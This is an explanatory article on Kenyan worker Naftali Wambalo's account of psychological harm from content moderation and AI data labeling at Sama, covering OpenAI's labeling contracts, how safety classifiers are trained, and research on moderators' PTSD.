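# Naftali Wambalo on psychological harm from AI training and content moderation work

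## What Wambalo says the work was and what it did to him

Naftali Wambalo is a Kenyan data worker and father of two with a college degree in mathematics. In Nairobi he labeled images and reviewed violent, sexual and abusive material for Sama, an American outsourcing company that supplied workers to Meta, the owner of Facebook, and to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He became publicly known on 24 November 2024, when he appeared on the American television program *60 Minutes*, in CBS News' *Training AI takes heavy toll on Kenyans working for $2 an hour*. He told interviewer Lesley Stahl the work had changed him for the worse, and he called for better-qualified help than Sama's counseling. He is one of nearly 200 workers suing Sama and Meta in a Kenyan court.

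His public statements fill a few minutes of television. They contain several distinct claims, though, and some are much easier to support than others.

### Sama and the Nairobi trade

Sama, also called Samasource, is based in San Francisco and employed more than 3,000 people in Kenya when CBS made its report. Technology companies that need many people to sort data usually pay an outsourcing company, which recruits, employs and pays the workers. Wambalo and the two Sama colleagues who appeared with him, Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan and Nathan Nkunzimana, worked under this arrangement for about $2 an hour before tax.

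CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future* put unemployment among young Kenyans as high as 67%, with a million more of them entering the job market every year. President William Ruto has promised a million jobs through IT-enabled services and is counting on companies like Sama to supply them, according to Fairwork (2025), an Oxford research project on working conditions. Widespread English and good internet access helped make Kenya a hub for this labor, but WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* reported that by June 2026 so many people had entered the market that work had become hard to find. 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence* describes a few days its reporter spent in Kenya in 2026 to speak at a conference about AI and journalism. Nearly everyone the reporter talked to there had labeled data or moderated content, or knew someone who had. In April 2026,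 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 workers in Kenya after Meta ended a major contract, as Nzomo reported in *BPO giant Samasource to cut over 1,000 jobs after Meta ends contract* (2026).

A mathematics graduate who found a job in artificial intelligence in this market had reason to be pleased, and CBS described Wambalo as elated.

### Labeling and moderation

Data labeling means tagging text, images or video so that an AI system can learn from the examples. A labeler might draw a box around a pedestrian in a street scene and label it "pedestrian". After enough such examples, a model can pick out pedestrians in untagged pictures. Labelers also circle abnormalities in medical scans so that a model can learn to detect them.

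Content moderators review what people post on a platform to decide whether it breaks the platform's rules. Mahlet Yilma, who moderated Facebook posts at Sama in Nairobi, described the routine in an affidavit that the judge summarized in the Employment and Labour Relations Court's *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023). She was supposed to watch the first and last 15 seconds of a video, check them against Meta's policies, and then leave the post up or take it down. Her trainers told recruits to average 60 seconds or less per item. Her daily load was 500 to 1,000 items, which leaves about 29 to 58 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift.

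In practice the two jobs overlap. A moderator who takes down a video as violent has also labeled it violent, and engineers can use that decision as a training example. Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, goes further and argued in Radio Generation's *Mutemi* in April 2026 that a content moderator is essentially a worker who trains AI. Sama also did both kinds of work. It told its staff that it began moderating content in March 2019, and in January 2023 it announced that it would stop and concentrate on labeling images and video.

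CBS and the court record seem to describe Wambalo's work differently. CBS presented him as a "human in the loop", one of the people who sort and label data to train AI. In the Employment and Labour Relations Court's *Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), "Naftali Andati Wambalo" is the 77th petitioner in a suit by people who describe themselves as Facebook content moderators recruited through Sama. He may have held two jobs in succession, or one job that fit both descriptions. CBS did not give dates for his employment or say which client's project exposed him to the worst material. His place in the suit against Meta and CBS's description of the material as coming from social media both suggest it was Facebook's. Sama also did a separate text-labeling project for OpenAI, but nothing he said on air places him on it.

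### His account

Wambalo began by labeling household objects in videos and images. He told Stahl, for example, that he would tag a television or a microwave so that the AI could learn to identify it. He also sorted faces by skin color into white, black and Asian. None of this was distressing in itself, but the work was fast and insecure. The three colleagues said that Sama hired them by the project and pressed them to finish sooner than the client required, which Sama denies. Workers who completed a six-month contract in three months could go unpaid for the other three. Wambalo said they were rewarded for their speed with a thank-you, a bottle of soda and two pieces of fried chicken.

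His other assignment was to train AI to recognize pornography, hate speech and excessive violence and weed them out of social media. On air he named killings, suicide, the physical and sexual abuse of children, and sexual acts with animals. Stahl asked whether this went on all day. *Training AI Takes a Heavy Toll on Kenyans*, a commercial transcript from Rev, gives his answer as "Eight hours a day, 40 hours a week." Gebrekidan had sworn to the same hours in her own 2023 affidavit, eight a day and five days a week, so the figure is very likely right for the length of the shift. It is less informative about exposure, because Wambalo did not give the share of a day's items that fell into the worst categories.

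Wambalo said he was a different person after the job. The only specific effect he described was an aversion to sex, which he said came from the sexual material and had damaged his marriage. He named no diagnosis of his own, but Nkunzimana told Stahl that a psychiatrist had evaluated the workers a few months earlier and found them all sick.

### What he claims and what he asks for

Wambalo's central claim is that the work harmed him. His testimony is the best evidence of what he looked at and how he feels now, but it is weaker evidence of the cause. He can only compare himself before and after the job, and no one can observe the life he would have led without it. That is no reason to doubt him, but the causal claim needs evidence from outside the interview, from clinicians and from studies of many such workers.

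In his complaint about counseling, Wambalo asked for psychiatrists and for psychologists, "qualified, who know exactly what we are going through", and he agreed when Stahl suggested the phrase "trauma experts". He did not tell Stahl that Sama offered no counseling. He wanted counselors who were both professionally qualified and familiar with this particular kind of injury. Sama replied that "fully-licensed professionals" provided the counseling, which addresses only the first requirement, because a licensed counselor may have no training in what prolonged exposure to such material does to a person.

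The complaint also predates the broadcast. In March 2023 the moderators asked the court to order proper medical, psychiatric and psychological care in place of what they called "wellness counselling", and Gebrekidan swore that Sama's wellness counselors were neither psychiatrists nor psychologists. Forty-three moderators filed that petition. Judging by his number on the list, Wambalo was among those the court added on 13 April. It would therefore be unfair to suppose that he invented the demand for television. But he and Gebrekidan are parties to the same suit and share lawyers, so their agreement about the counselors should not count as independent corroboration.

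Stahl asked whether the big companies knew how the work was affecting people. "It's their job to know," Wambalo said, because they are the ones providing the work. This is a claim about duty, and it would hold even if every executive at Meta were ignorant of the conditions in Nairobi. In the same exchange, Gebrekidan made a different and bolder claim, that the companies do know and do not care, which would take internal documents or testimony to establish. Wambalo's claim needs an argument for why a company that provides work through a contractor owes anything to the contractor's staff, and he gave only the shortest form of one. The argument is still a natural one, because if Meta wrote the rules, sent the posts and set the targets, as the moderators contend, it was better placed than anyone to know what the job involved.

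Wambalo accepts that the business may go on, and he never asked in the broadcast for the work to stop. If the big technology companies are going to continue, he said, "they have to do it the right way." He was talking about pay, and about the idea that a job worth $30 an hour in the United States is worth $2 in Kenya, though people who quote the line tend to apply it to his whole complaint. Applying it to mental health is an inference, but a fair one, because he went on to ask for psychiatrists and psychologists.

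### What his colleagues added

Gebrekidan and Nkunzimana joined Wambalo for the interview, and later retellings have sometimes mixed up the three accounts. Gebrekidan reviewed graphic material from war and reported flashbacks whenever she talks about it. She said she now finds it easier to cry than to hold a conversation, and that she had seen people lose their jobs for complaining. Nkunzimana, who took the job because he had a family to feed, described gradually withdrawing from other people until "it's you alone". Avoidance and intrusive memories are symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but what the two said on television does not establish a diagnosis for them, still less for Wambalo, who mentioned neither symptom.

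The charge that recruiters hid the nature of the work also comes mainly from his colleagues. Gebrekidan said she had been told to expect a translation job. CBS showed an advertisement for call-center agents to help resolve inquiries "empathetically", and Stahl reported that the workers felt such notices had tricked them. Wambalo is not on record about how he was recruited. The charge has better support than most of what the program aired, because Yilma had sworn to something very similar a year and a half earlier. By her account, she answered a notice in Ethiopia in April 2019 for Amharic-speaking call-center agents in Nairobi. The interviewers asked her what she found offensive on social media, which struck her as odd. Her offer letter gave her job title as "Content Moderator" but didn't explain what that was, and she flew to Nairobi four days after the date on the letter. She learned what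 the work was during training.

If that was the usual practice, it bears on Wambalo's claim of harm, because a person who knows what a job involves can decline it or at least prepare. Yilma swore that nobody discussed with her how the material might affect her mental health. It is unknown whether anyone discussed this with Wambalo.

### How far the record goes

Almost everything known about Wambalo's experience comes from one edited broadcast. Stahl supplied some of the key phrases, including "all day long" and "trauma experts", and he agreed. Three plaintiffs answered questions together while their case was pending. None of this makes the testimony false, and CBS did put the workers' main complaints to the companies and report their replies. But viewers heard only what the editors kept, and nobody on the program questioned Wambalo closely about dates, projects or any counseling sessions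 he had attended.

Later coverage repeats the same few minutes of Wambalo's CBS interview, so it is not independent evidence. CBS aired the report again on 29 June 2025, according to its *Episode Guide*. In Kenya, Citizen Digital's *Kenyans who trained OpenAI models decry low pay, poor working conditions* retold the program and reworded some of his remarks inside the quotation marks. In Hong Kong, The Standard's *Labeling the unbearable* did much the same. It quotes him describing his job as teaching AI "to think and act like humans", a smoother version of a sentence from the broadcast, and refers to Gebrekidan, a woman, as an unnamed man. It adds that Wambalo had first hoped for a career in teaching or academic research. That is plausible for a mathematics graduate, but the newspaper gave no source for it and showed no sign of having spoken to him. Wambalo does not appear to have given another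 interview in 2025 or 2026.

The court record is the only independent record of Wambalo. It shows that he joined the suit nineteen months before the broadcast, as one of a group who said that moderating Facebook had damaged their mental health and that they had been given inadequate support. The petitioners made these allegations collectively, and the judge recorded them without deciding whether they were true. The court was due to rule in February 2026 but postponed the ruling, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

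## How labeled examples of abuse become a chatbot's safety filter

CBS described Wambalo's second assignment as training AI to recognize abusive material and remove it from social media. OpenAI used the same technique to make ChatGPT suitable for public use, and Sama workers in Nairobi labeled some of the examples. The two projects were probably separate, though press accounts often treat them as one.

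### From web text to blocked output

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns to write by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. Some of that text is hateful or violent, and the model learns to produce that too. Perrigo (2023), in the TIME magazine investigation *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported that GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks for this reason. Nobody could clean the data by hand, because hundreds of people would have needed decades to read it.

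OpenAI adopted this method from social media companies such as Facebook. People label a sample of passages by category, and engineers use the labels to train a classifier, which can then sort passages that no person has read. The classifier can check a chatbot's answer before the user sees it and remove abusive passages from the text used to train later models. OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo that Sama's workers had contributed to both uses.

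*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a classifier of this kind. It uses five broad categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Some are graded by severity. For violence, extremely graphic material is the highest grade, followed by threats or support for violence, while a neutral account of a violent event is acceptable. The classifier gives each passage eight scores between 0 and 1, one for each broad category and one for each of three especially serious subcategories, such as sexual content involving minors.

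A labeler might read a forum post that approves of a street beating and enter 1 for violence and 0 for the other seven labels. Early in training, the classifier might give the post a violence score *p* of 0.30. A common penalty for a passage labeled 1 is −ln *p*, which falls from about 1.20 when *p* is 0.30 to about 0.11 when *p* is 0.90, so the training program adjusts the classifier to raise the score. For a newspaper report of the same beating, labeled 0, the penalty is −ln(1 − *p*), so the program adjusts the classifier to lower the score. After thousands of such corrections, the classifier should respond to approval of violence, not just to the word "beating".

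Later, a user asks the chatbot for a speech, and the draft answer praises a different beating in words no labeler saw. The classifier scores it 0.92. If the company blocks everything above 0.80, the user gets a refusal instead of the speech. The company could use the same score to drop a web page from the next model's training data. These figures are illustrative, but companies do have to choose a threshold, and a lower one catches more abuse but also blocks more newspaper reports.

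### What labelers have to read

Examples of the worst material are rare in ordinary use. Among the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats, so someone reading 100,000 random prompts would find about 17 such threats.

OpenAI's researchers therefore used an early version of the classifier to choose what people should label. They ran it on a large random batch of user text, with personal details masked. From that batch they took some passages at random, some with a high score for a category, and some with a score near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. People labeled these passages, and the researchers retrained the classifier and repeated the process. In a test with three rounds of about 2,000 passages each, roughly 40% of the passages chosen this way contained something undesired, compared with 3.4% of those chosen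 at random.

That is excellent for the filter but bad for the person labeling the passages. A batch of 70 would contain about 28 abusive passages instead of two or three. These figures come from OpenAI's own traffic, not from the work in Nairobi, but any company that pays labelers by the hour has little reason to buy labels for thousands of harmless passages.

Quality control requires people to read more passages. The researchers held regular sessions on ambiguous cases and on disagreements between outside labelers and OpenAI's auditors, then made the instructions more precise. In each category, the auditors checked ten passages that labelers had marked as undesired and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%. To find mistakes, the team split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, used each model to score the other half, and flagged passages where the model's score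 conflicted with the label. If more than 30% of an audited sample of these passages were mislabeled, people labeled all the flagged passages again.

OpenAI was already trying to supplement human work with machine-written text. GPT-3 wrote some of the first examples for categories such as self-harm, where public data was scarce. In 2022, the researchers scored classifiers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for catching more undesired text with fewer false alarms. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples to public data raised the hate score from 0.417 to 0.551, and adding 60,000 labeled passages from real traffic then raised it to 0.843. For self-harm, the synthetic examples raised the score only from 0.063 to 0.086, while the real ones then raised it to 0.621. The test passages came from the same traffic, which favored the real examples, but the filter also had to work on that traffic.

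### OpenAI's contracts with Sama

TIME published Perrigo's investigation on 18 January 2023. It drew on hundreds of pages of internal Sama and OpenAI documents, including payslips, and on anonymous interviews with four Sama employees who had worked on the project. The information about contracts and deliveries comes from the documents, while much of the description of daily work comes from the employees.

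OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. That November, it began sending Sama tens of thousands of text passages, many apparently from the worst parts of the web. About three dozen workers in three teams labeled sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, and Perrigo calculated that the labelers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74 and said the $12.50 also had to cover its other costs.

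Those labels may well have gone into the classifier that Markov and colleagues described, since the subjects overlap and Sama delivered its last batch five months before their paper appeared. But OpenAI's statement to Perrigo did not identify the tool, and the company does not disclose its outsourcers, so Sama may not have been the only supplier.

Sama and its workers disagree about the workload. Three employees told Perrigo that they had to read and label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every 2.2 to 3.6 minutes. Sama put the number at 70, or one about every 7.7 minutes. Passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. At 250 words a minute, a 1,000-word passage takes four minutes to read, not counting the time needed to choose a label. On the workers' figures, a labeler could read the long passages properly only by rushing the short ones.

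The contract total allows a rough check of how many passages workers labeled per shift. OpenAI said the contracts came to about $150,000 in the end, which at $12.50 an hour buys 12,000 hours, or some 1,330 nine-hour shifts. That would yield about 93,000 labels at Sama's figure of 70 passages a shift, or 200,000 to 333,000 at the workers' figure of 150 to 250. Perrigo wrote of tens of thousands of passages, so Sama's figure fits better if one person labeled each passage once. If several people labeled or checked each passage, the workers' figure fits too. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had set no productivity targets.

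In March 2022 a labeler was reading an explicit story that began with clear coercion and then became ambiguous about consent. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence. The document Perrigo saw contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment. The job needed people because a list of forbidden words could not have settled cases like this. The answer depended on how the story developed and where OpenAI wanted to draw the line, and she had to read the whole passage closely to notice the ambiguity. Unanswered questions like hers have the same effect as imprecise instructions, which, Markov and colleagues warned, make labelers rely on their own judgment and produce inconsistent labels that confuse the classifier.

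### How the work ended

In February 2022 Sama began a pilot project, apparently unrelated to ChatGPT, to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. According to a billing document that Perrigo reviewed, Sama delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, and some were labeled with OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Within weeks Sama canceled all its work for OpenAI, eight months earlier than planned.

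Sama said that the agreement had not mentioned illegal content, that OpenAI had added instructions covering it after work began, and that staff in East Africa had objected at once. OpenAI called it a miscommunication. It said it had never wanted images of child abuse and had not opened the images in question, so it could not confirm what they showed.

Four employees said they were told that the cause was instead Perrigo's earlier exposé of Sama's moderation work for Facebook, which TIME published on 14 February. Three days later, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior colleagues that the company would be winding down the OpenAI work. The timing supports the workers' account but does not rule out Sama's, since the image pilot took place in the same month and a company already embarrassed by one story had good reason to drop a project that could produce a worse one.

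The end of the work was a mixed relief for the labelers. Managers told them that Sama did not want to expose them to such content again, and one labeler recalled that they replied, "for us, it was a way to provide for our families." Some lost their jobs, but most moved to other projects and lost a monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit material. For a junior labeler with a basic salary of $170 a month, the bonus was nearly 30% of combined salary and bonus.

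### Did Wambalo's work feed ChatGPT?

Several outlets have presented Wambalo as one of the people who cleaned up ChatGPT. Business Today, a Kenyan news site, combined his interview with the pay range Perrigo found for the OpenAI project. Citizen Digital's headline was about Kenyans "who trained OpenAI models". WeeTracker's *OpenAI Paid Sama $12 An Hour Per Worker—Kenyans Only Got $2* (2024) said he labeled data for companies like OpenAI and Meta.

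CBS's report made the confusion easy. It introduced Wambalo's kind of work as training AI for several companies, including OpenAI, and gave OpenAI's hourly rate just before his complaint about pay. Lesley Stahl then reported that "some of the projects for Meta and OpenAI" had harmed workers, without saying who had worked on which. In Rev's transcript, Stahl names ChatGPT when she asks whether the big companies know how the work affects people, and Wambalo answers without naming any company.

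The details Wambalo gave suggest that he did not work on the OpenAI contracts. He told Stahl that he labeled "videos and images", while the three OpenAI teams labeled text. The social media setting that CBS News described and his part in the moderators' suit suggest that he worked on Facebook content instead. He could conceivably have worked on the OpenAI image pilot, but that was a small collection job that ended within weeks, and no known account connects him with it or with the text teams.

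Wambalo could plausibly have done both labeling and moderation. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who worked with harmful content in 2023, and 25 of them did more than one of three jobs: moderation, labeling and testing AI models. The researchers recruited through contacts and referrals, so the proportion may not hold for the industry. Either way, the only link between Wambalo's work and ChatGPT was most likely the method, but his claim of injury does not depend on which company used the labels.

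### How laboratories build filters now

Laboratories no longer need a person to label every training example. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, starts from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is and isn't permitted. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how these rules produce labeled training data, and Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* confirms that the data is synthetic. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) fixes its rules before any examples are generated. The rules also protect legitimate uses such as journalism and victim support, and the generated data includes harmless examples that resemble harmful ones in topic and vocabulary. These serve the same purpose as the newspaper report in the example of the beating.

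Other filters apply a written policy directly. A traditional classifier has to infer the policy from labeled examples, so it must be retrained when the policy changes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented a model that takes a written policy and a passage and gives a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) supplied ready-made policies for that model. The filter in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) can also apply a custom policy to both images and text.

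These systems still rely on human judgment, though less of it per example. OpenAI trained the internal predecessor of its policy-reading model by rewarding it for matching human experts' correct judgments. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reported that the larger public model labeled a passage correctly under several policies at once only 46.3% of the time, and the internal one 52.2%. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labeled samples could still do better than these models on complex risks. Classifiers are also faster and cheaper to run, so for subjects such as self-harm OpenAI uses small ones to pick out relevant content and a reasoning model to review it. Meta trained Llama Guard 3 on a mixture of synthetic and human-labeled data, according to the survey of filters in *RSafe* (2025).

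Classifiers are also still used to clean training data. Anthropic lists classification among the methods it used to filter the data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a 2026 model. Computers can detect known images of child abuse without people having to view them repeatedly, by comparing a file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with those of confirmed images. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the American clearinghouse for missing and exploited children. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matches and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material, which has no confirmed fingerprint to match.

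### The people who still see the material

Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) noted in *Locating Risk* that as automation takes over routine tasks, the work left to people shifts toward sensitive material. They interviewed 23 people who design tasks for online crowd workers, who are paid by the task. Seventeen had handled hate speech and nine violent and graphic content. Their warnings varied widely. One designer named the hate speech and explained why it might distress people, while another thought an accurate task description was warning enough. One let workers quit at any point, but those who did lost their pay. Most of these designers were in the United States, and all had agreed to talk about risk, so others may well warn less.

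People also test finished models for harmful output, which the industry calls red-teaming. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that this differs importantly from moderation because testers play malicious users and create the harmful material themselves, then record it and start again, while moderators mostly review what someone else has made. Testers in earlier interviews and press accounts reported guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts, although those in a study by Anthropic felt positively about the work. Such accounts establish that some testers suffer but cannot show how many.

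The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which ConductAtlas quotes, lists safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the jobs Anthropic gives to outside workers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that about 50,000 people produced some 133 million exchanges on the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Only some of these exchanges were red-teaming, and most of the 50,000 may never have seen anything like the material Wambalo described.

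## Evidence that reviewing abusive material causes psychological injury

Wambalo blames the change in himself on material he viewed on a screen, while he was in no physical danger. American psychiatrists have accepted since 2013 that viewing such material can injure people, as an assault or a war can. It is harder to establish how often this work injures people and whether it injured the moderators in Nairobi.

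### PTSD and secondary traumatic stress

A diagnosis of PTSD requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. The American diagnostic manual, which *Beyond Criterion A* quotes, recognizes four kinds of exposure: living through the event, seeing it in person, learning that it happened to a close relative or friend, and repeated or extreme exposure to its details. The manual's examples of the last kind include a police officer who repeatedly deals with the details of child abuse. Pictures and video count only when viewing them is part of a person's work, so the same video can meet the requirement for a moderator but not for a Facebook user. Viewers who don't meet the requirement can still suffer. *Why the COVID-19 pandemic is a traumatic stressor* cites research on the Boston Marathon bombings that linked media exposure to higher acute stress than direct exposure.

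The patient must also have intrusive memories, avoid reminders of the trauma, think or feel more negatively than before, and be unusually alert or reactive. These symptoms must last more than a month and cause significant distress or impairment.

Woodhams and Duran (2024), in *A model for secondary traumatic stress following workplace exposure to traumatic material*, use "secondary traumatic stress" for symptoms nearly identical to those of PTSD in someone who was exposed to the details of a traumatic event but did not live through it. Since 2013 the definition of PTSD has covered such cases when the exposure is repeated or extreme. Vicarious trauma, by contrast, is a harmful change in how people see themselves, others and the world, according to *An exploration of the personal experiences of digital forensics analysts*. Wambalo's remark that he became a different person would fit that description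 at least as well as it fits PTSD.

### How viewing could cause symptoms

People learn fear by watching others as well as from their own experience. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who avoids an intersection after seeing a car crash there on television. Such a lesson is useful when it concerns one dangerous intersection, but a moderator may learn hundreds of them in a week.

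Woodhams and Duran also suggest why the fear might last. They draw on a model of PTSD by the psychologists Anke Ehlers and David Clark, in which symptoms persist because a memory makes the person feel threatened in the present. A woman who survives a crash can eventually place it in her own past. A moderator who watches a stranger being assaulted in a nightclub can't do this, because the event was never part of her life. When she next goes to a nightclub, the music or the lighting may bring the memory back. If she then stays away from nightclubs, she feels better at once but never learns that an ordinary night out is safe. Reviewing so many cases also makes danger seem to be everywhere.

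Much of this is a proposal, and Woodhams and Duran call for studies that follow workers from before their first exposure. The early steps have some experimental support. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026), 309 online volunteers judged 32 images, most of them disturbing, against rules modeled on Facebook's. Their anxiety and negative mood rose during the task. Afterward, they read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind unbidden, which happened to many of them. The rise in anxiety is only a before-and-after comparison, because no group viewed only harmless images. Brief distress is also far from a disorder, but intrusive memories are a central symptom of PTSD, and they began after a single short session.

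### The Kanyanya reports

On 4 December 2024, ten days after Wambalo appeared on *60 Minutes*, the moderators' lawyers filed medical reports by Dr. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that 144 of the 185 people then in the claim had volunteered for assessment. They had worked for Sama between 2019 and 2023.

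Kanyanya diagnosed PTSD, generalized anxiety disorder and major depressive disorder among Facebook moderators, and concluded that the work was the primary cause. *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) reports that he rated the PTSD of 81% of the group as severe or extremely severe, and that their symptoms had lasted at least a year after they left the job. At least 40 moderators were misusing alcohol, drugs or medication to cope. In one record that CNN saw, a moderator described frequent nightmares, vivid flashbacks and paranoia.

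Some of the people he examined reported that their marriages had broken down and that they had lost their desire for sex. These complaints closely resemble the aversion to sex and the damaged marriage that Wambalo described on television. Neither Stockwell nor Odongo says whether Wambalo was among the 144. Nearly four in five claimants were, so it would not be surprising if he was, but that proportion alone doesn't confirm it.

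About 117 of the 144 claimants Kanyanya assessed, or 81%, had severe PTSD. Even if none of the 41 claimants who weren't assessed had it, the figure for all 185 would still be about 63%, so the choice to volunteer cannot explain most of the high rate. The larger unknown is the health of former moderators who never joined the suit. Martha Dark of Foxglove, a British non-profit that supports the case, overstated the result when she said the work had traumatized "100 percent of hundreds of former moderators" tested for PTSD, since Kanyanya had assessed 144.

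### How much the moderators saw

Odongo reports that Sama's moderators at first had 70 seconds to deal with each item and later only 50. A moderator who used all the allotted time and worked eight hours without a break would review about 411 items a day at 70 seconds each, or 576 at 50 seconds. A faster worker could review more, which may be why Mahlet Yilma, the Sama moderator whose affidavit described the routine, put her daily load at 500 to 1,000 items.

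Most of these items may have been harmless. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) reports that at TaskUs, another outsourcing company, even teams assigned to the worst material received benign and ambiguous posts. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed moderators outside the United States, who spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing content. At Sama's pace, that would be 154 to 216 items a day. The actual share of distressing items in Nairobi is unknown and could have been much higher or lower.

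### Was the job the cause?

Kanyanya's reports are good evidence that many of the claimants were ill. A senior psychiatrist signed the diagnoses, and some symptoms closely matched the material the moderators reviewed. For example, four moderators developed a fear of patterns of small holes after seeing images of decomposing bodies.

The reports are weaker as evidence of cause. Lawyers filed them to support a claim for damages, and *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that campaigners were still calling for compensation in November 2026. People whose suffering is real can still blame all their problems on the employer they are suing. The published accounts mention no comparison group, such as Sama employees who labeled household objects, and no examination of the moderators before they started work. Some moderators had also lived through armed conflict,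 which could itself have caused symptoms.

A history of trauma doesn't rule out the job as a cause, however. Woodhams and Duran cite a meta-analysis in which such a history modestly raised the risk of secondary traumatic stress among people who work with trauma victims. A moderator who had fled a war might therefore have been ill before taking the job, or might have been well until the work revived memories of the war. A clinician who examines the moderator once, years later, can hardly tell which happened.

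The moderators had also lost their jobs by the time Kanyanya saw them, and the city had few other jobs. Unemployment could explain some of the depression, though less plausibly the flashbacks to specific videos. Some of the harm from the job may also have come from working conditions rather than the images. Odongo describes supervisors who tracked activity to the minute and confidentiality rules that stopped moderators from talking about their work at home. Gauthier and colleagues found that moderators who had told fewer people about their work had more severe symptoms of PTSD and depression.

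*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from Barcelona of a 35-year-old woman with no relevant psychiatric record who developed PTSD after five years as a moderator. She had reviewed sexual violence and child abuse, and her symptoms included intrusive images of that material and an intense fear for her son's safety. The timing and content of her symptoms suggest that the work caused them. However, one case cannot establish how often this happens, and she might have fallen ill in another job.

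### Studies outside the courtroom

Research on larger groups is recent and limited. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found only a few scientific studies of moderators' well-being and little agreement on what such studies should measure.

Gauthier and colleagues ran two of the most careful studies. In the first, 166 moderators recruited in India, the Philippines, Colombia and Mexico filled in standard questionnaires. Of these, 43 (25.9%) scored above the cutoff for probable PTSD, and 48.5% scored above the cutoff for depression. In general-population surveys, the PTSD rate is usually between 0.2% and 8.4% in a given year. The paper also gives a PTSD figure of 47.8%, which is the same 43 people as a share of the 90 who reported a qualifying trauma.

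Their second study compared 19 American moderators with 26 data labelers and technical support workers who did not expect disturbing content. The groups were similar in age, education and income. Trained interviewers assessed everyone, a stricter test than a questionnaire, and found current PTSD in one moderator and none of the comparison workers. The questionnaire had put five of the same 19 moderators above its cutoff. If interviews reduced the count in the international sample by the same proportion, its 43 probable cases would fall to about nine, or 5%. Five people are too few for a reliable ratio, but the difference is a reason to be careful with rates from questionnaires.

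In the paper, interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms 1.50 standard deviations more severe than the comparison workers', a gap psychologists consider very large. Part of the gap comes from the method. Interviewers rated PTSD symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. All 19 moderators had one, because their work counted as one, but only one comparison worker did, so the other 25 scored zero. On the questionnaire, moderators averaged 16.1 and comparison workers 10.4, a difference that was not statistically significant.

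The depression results are fragile too. Moderators were about eight times as likely as comparison workers to have a current mood disorder, but that ratio is based on three cases among moderators and none among comparison workers. Eleven of the 19 moderators had suffered major depression at some point, compared with seven of the 26 comparison workers, and some of those episodes may have come before the job.

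When the researchers reassessed the American workers three months later, the gap in interviewer-rated PTSD severity remained, at 1.21 standard deviations, while the differences in depression were no longer significant. Negative thoughts and avoidant coping, such as drinking or giving up on a problem, predicted worse symptoms at follow-up, but hours spent on distressing content did not. Most participants spent about four hours a day or less on such content, so the study could not test the effects of a full shift of it. Gauthier and colleagues, whose work Microsoft funded, say they have not shown that moderation causes mental illness, but they conclude that it may put some workers at higher risk.

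*Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, the first survey by psychologist Ruth Spence and her colleagues at Middlesex University, linked more frequent exposure to abusive material with greater distress. The survey was anonymous and online, so traumatized moderators may have been the most likely to respond. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, largely avoided this problem by surveying a single company, where 160 of about 200 moderators took part. On a general distress scale from 0 to 40, 24.4% of them scored as moderately to severely distressed, compared with 34.6% in the earlier survey and 17.2% in a study of students.

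Of the 160 moderators, 28.7% reported daily exposure to content they found distressing. They scored 4.5 points higher for distress than those who saw such content weekly or monthly, and 8.7 points higher on a scale of secondary trauma. Both differences are substantial, at between 0.6 and 0.75 standard deviations. Scores were hardly worse with weekly or monthly exposure than with rarer exposure, so the pattern looks more like a jump at daily exposure than a steady rise, although Spence and DeMarco call it a dose-response effect. Moderators also judged for themselves what was distressing, and those who were already anxious or depressed would probably find more content distressing, so their symptoms may partly explain the exposure they reported.

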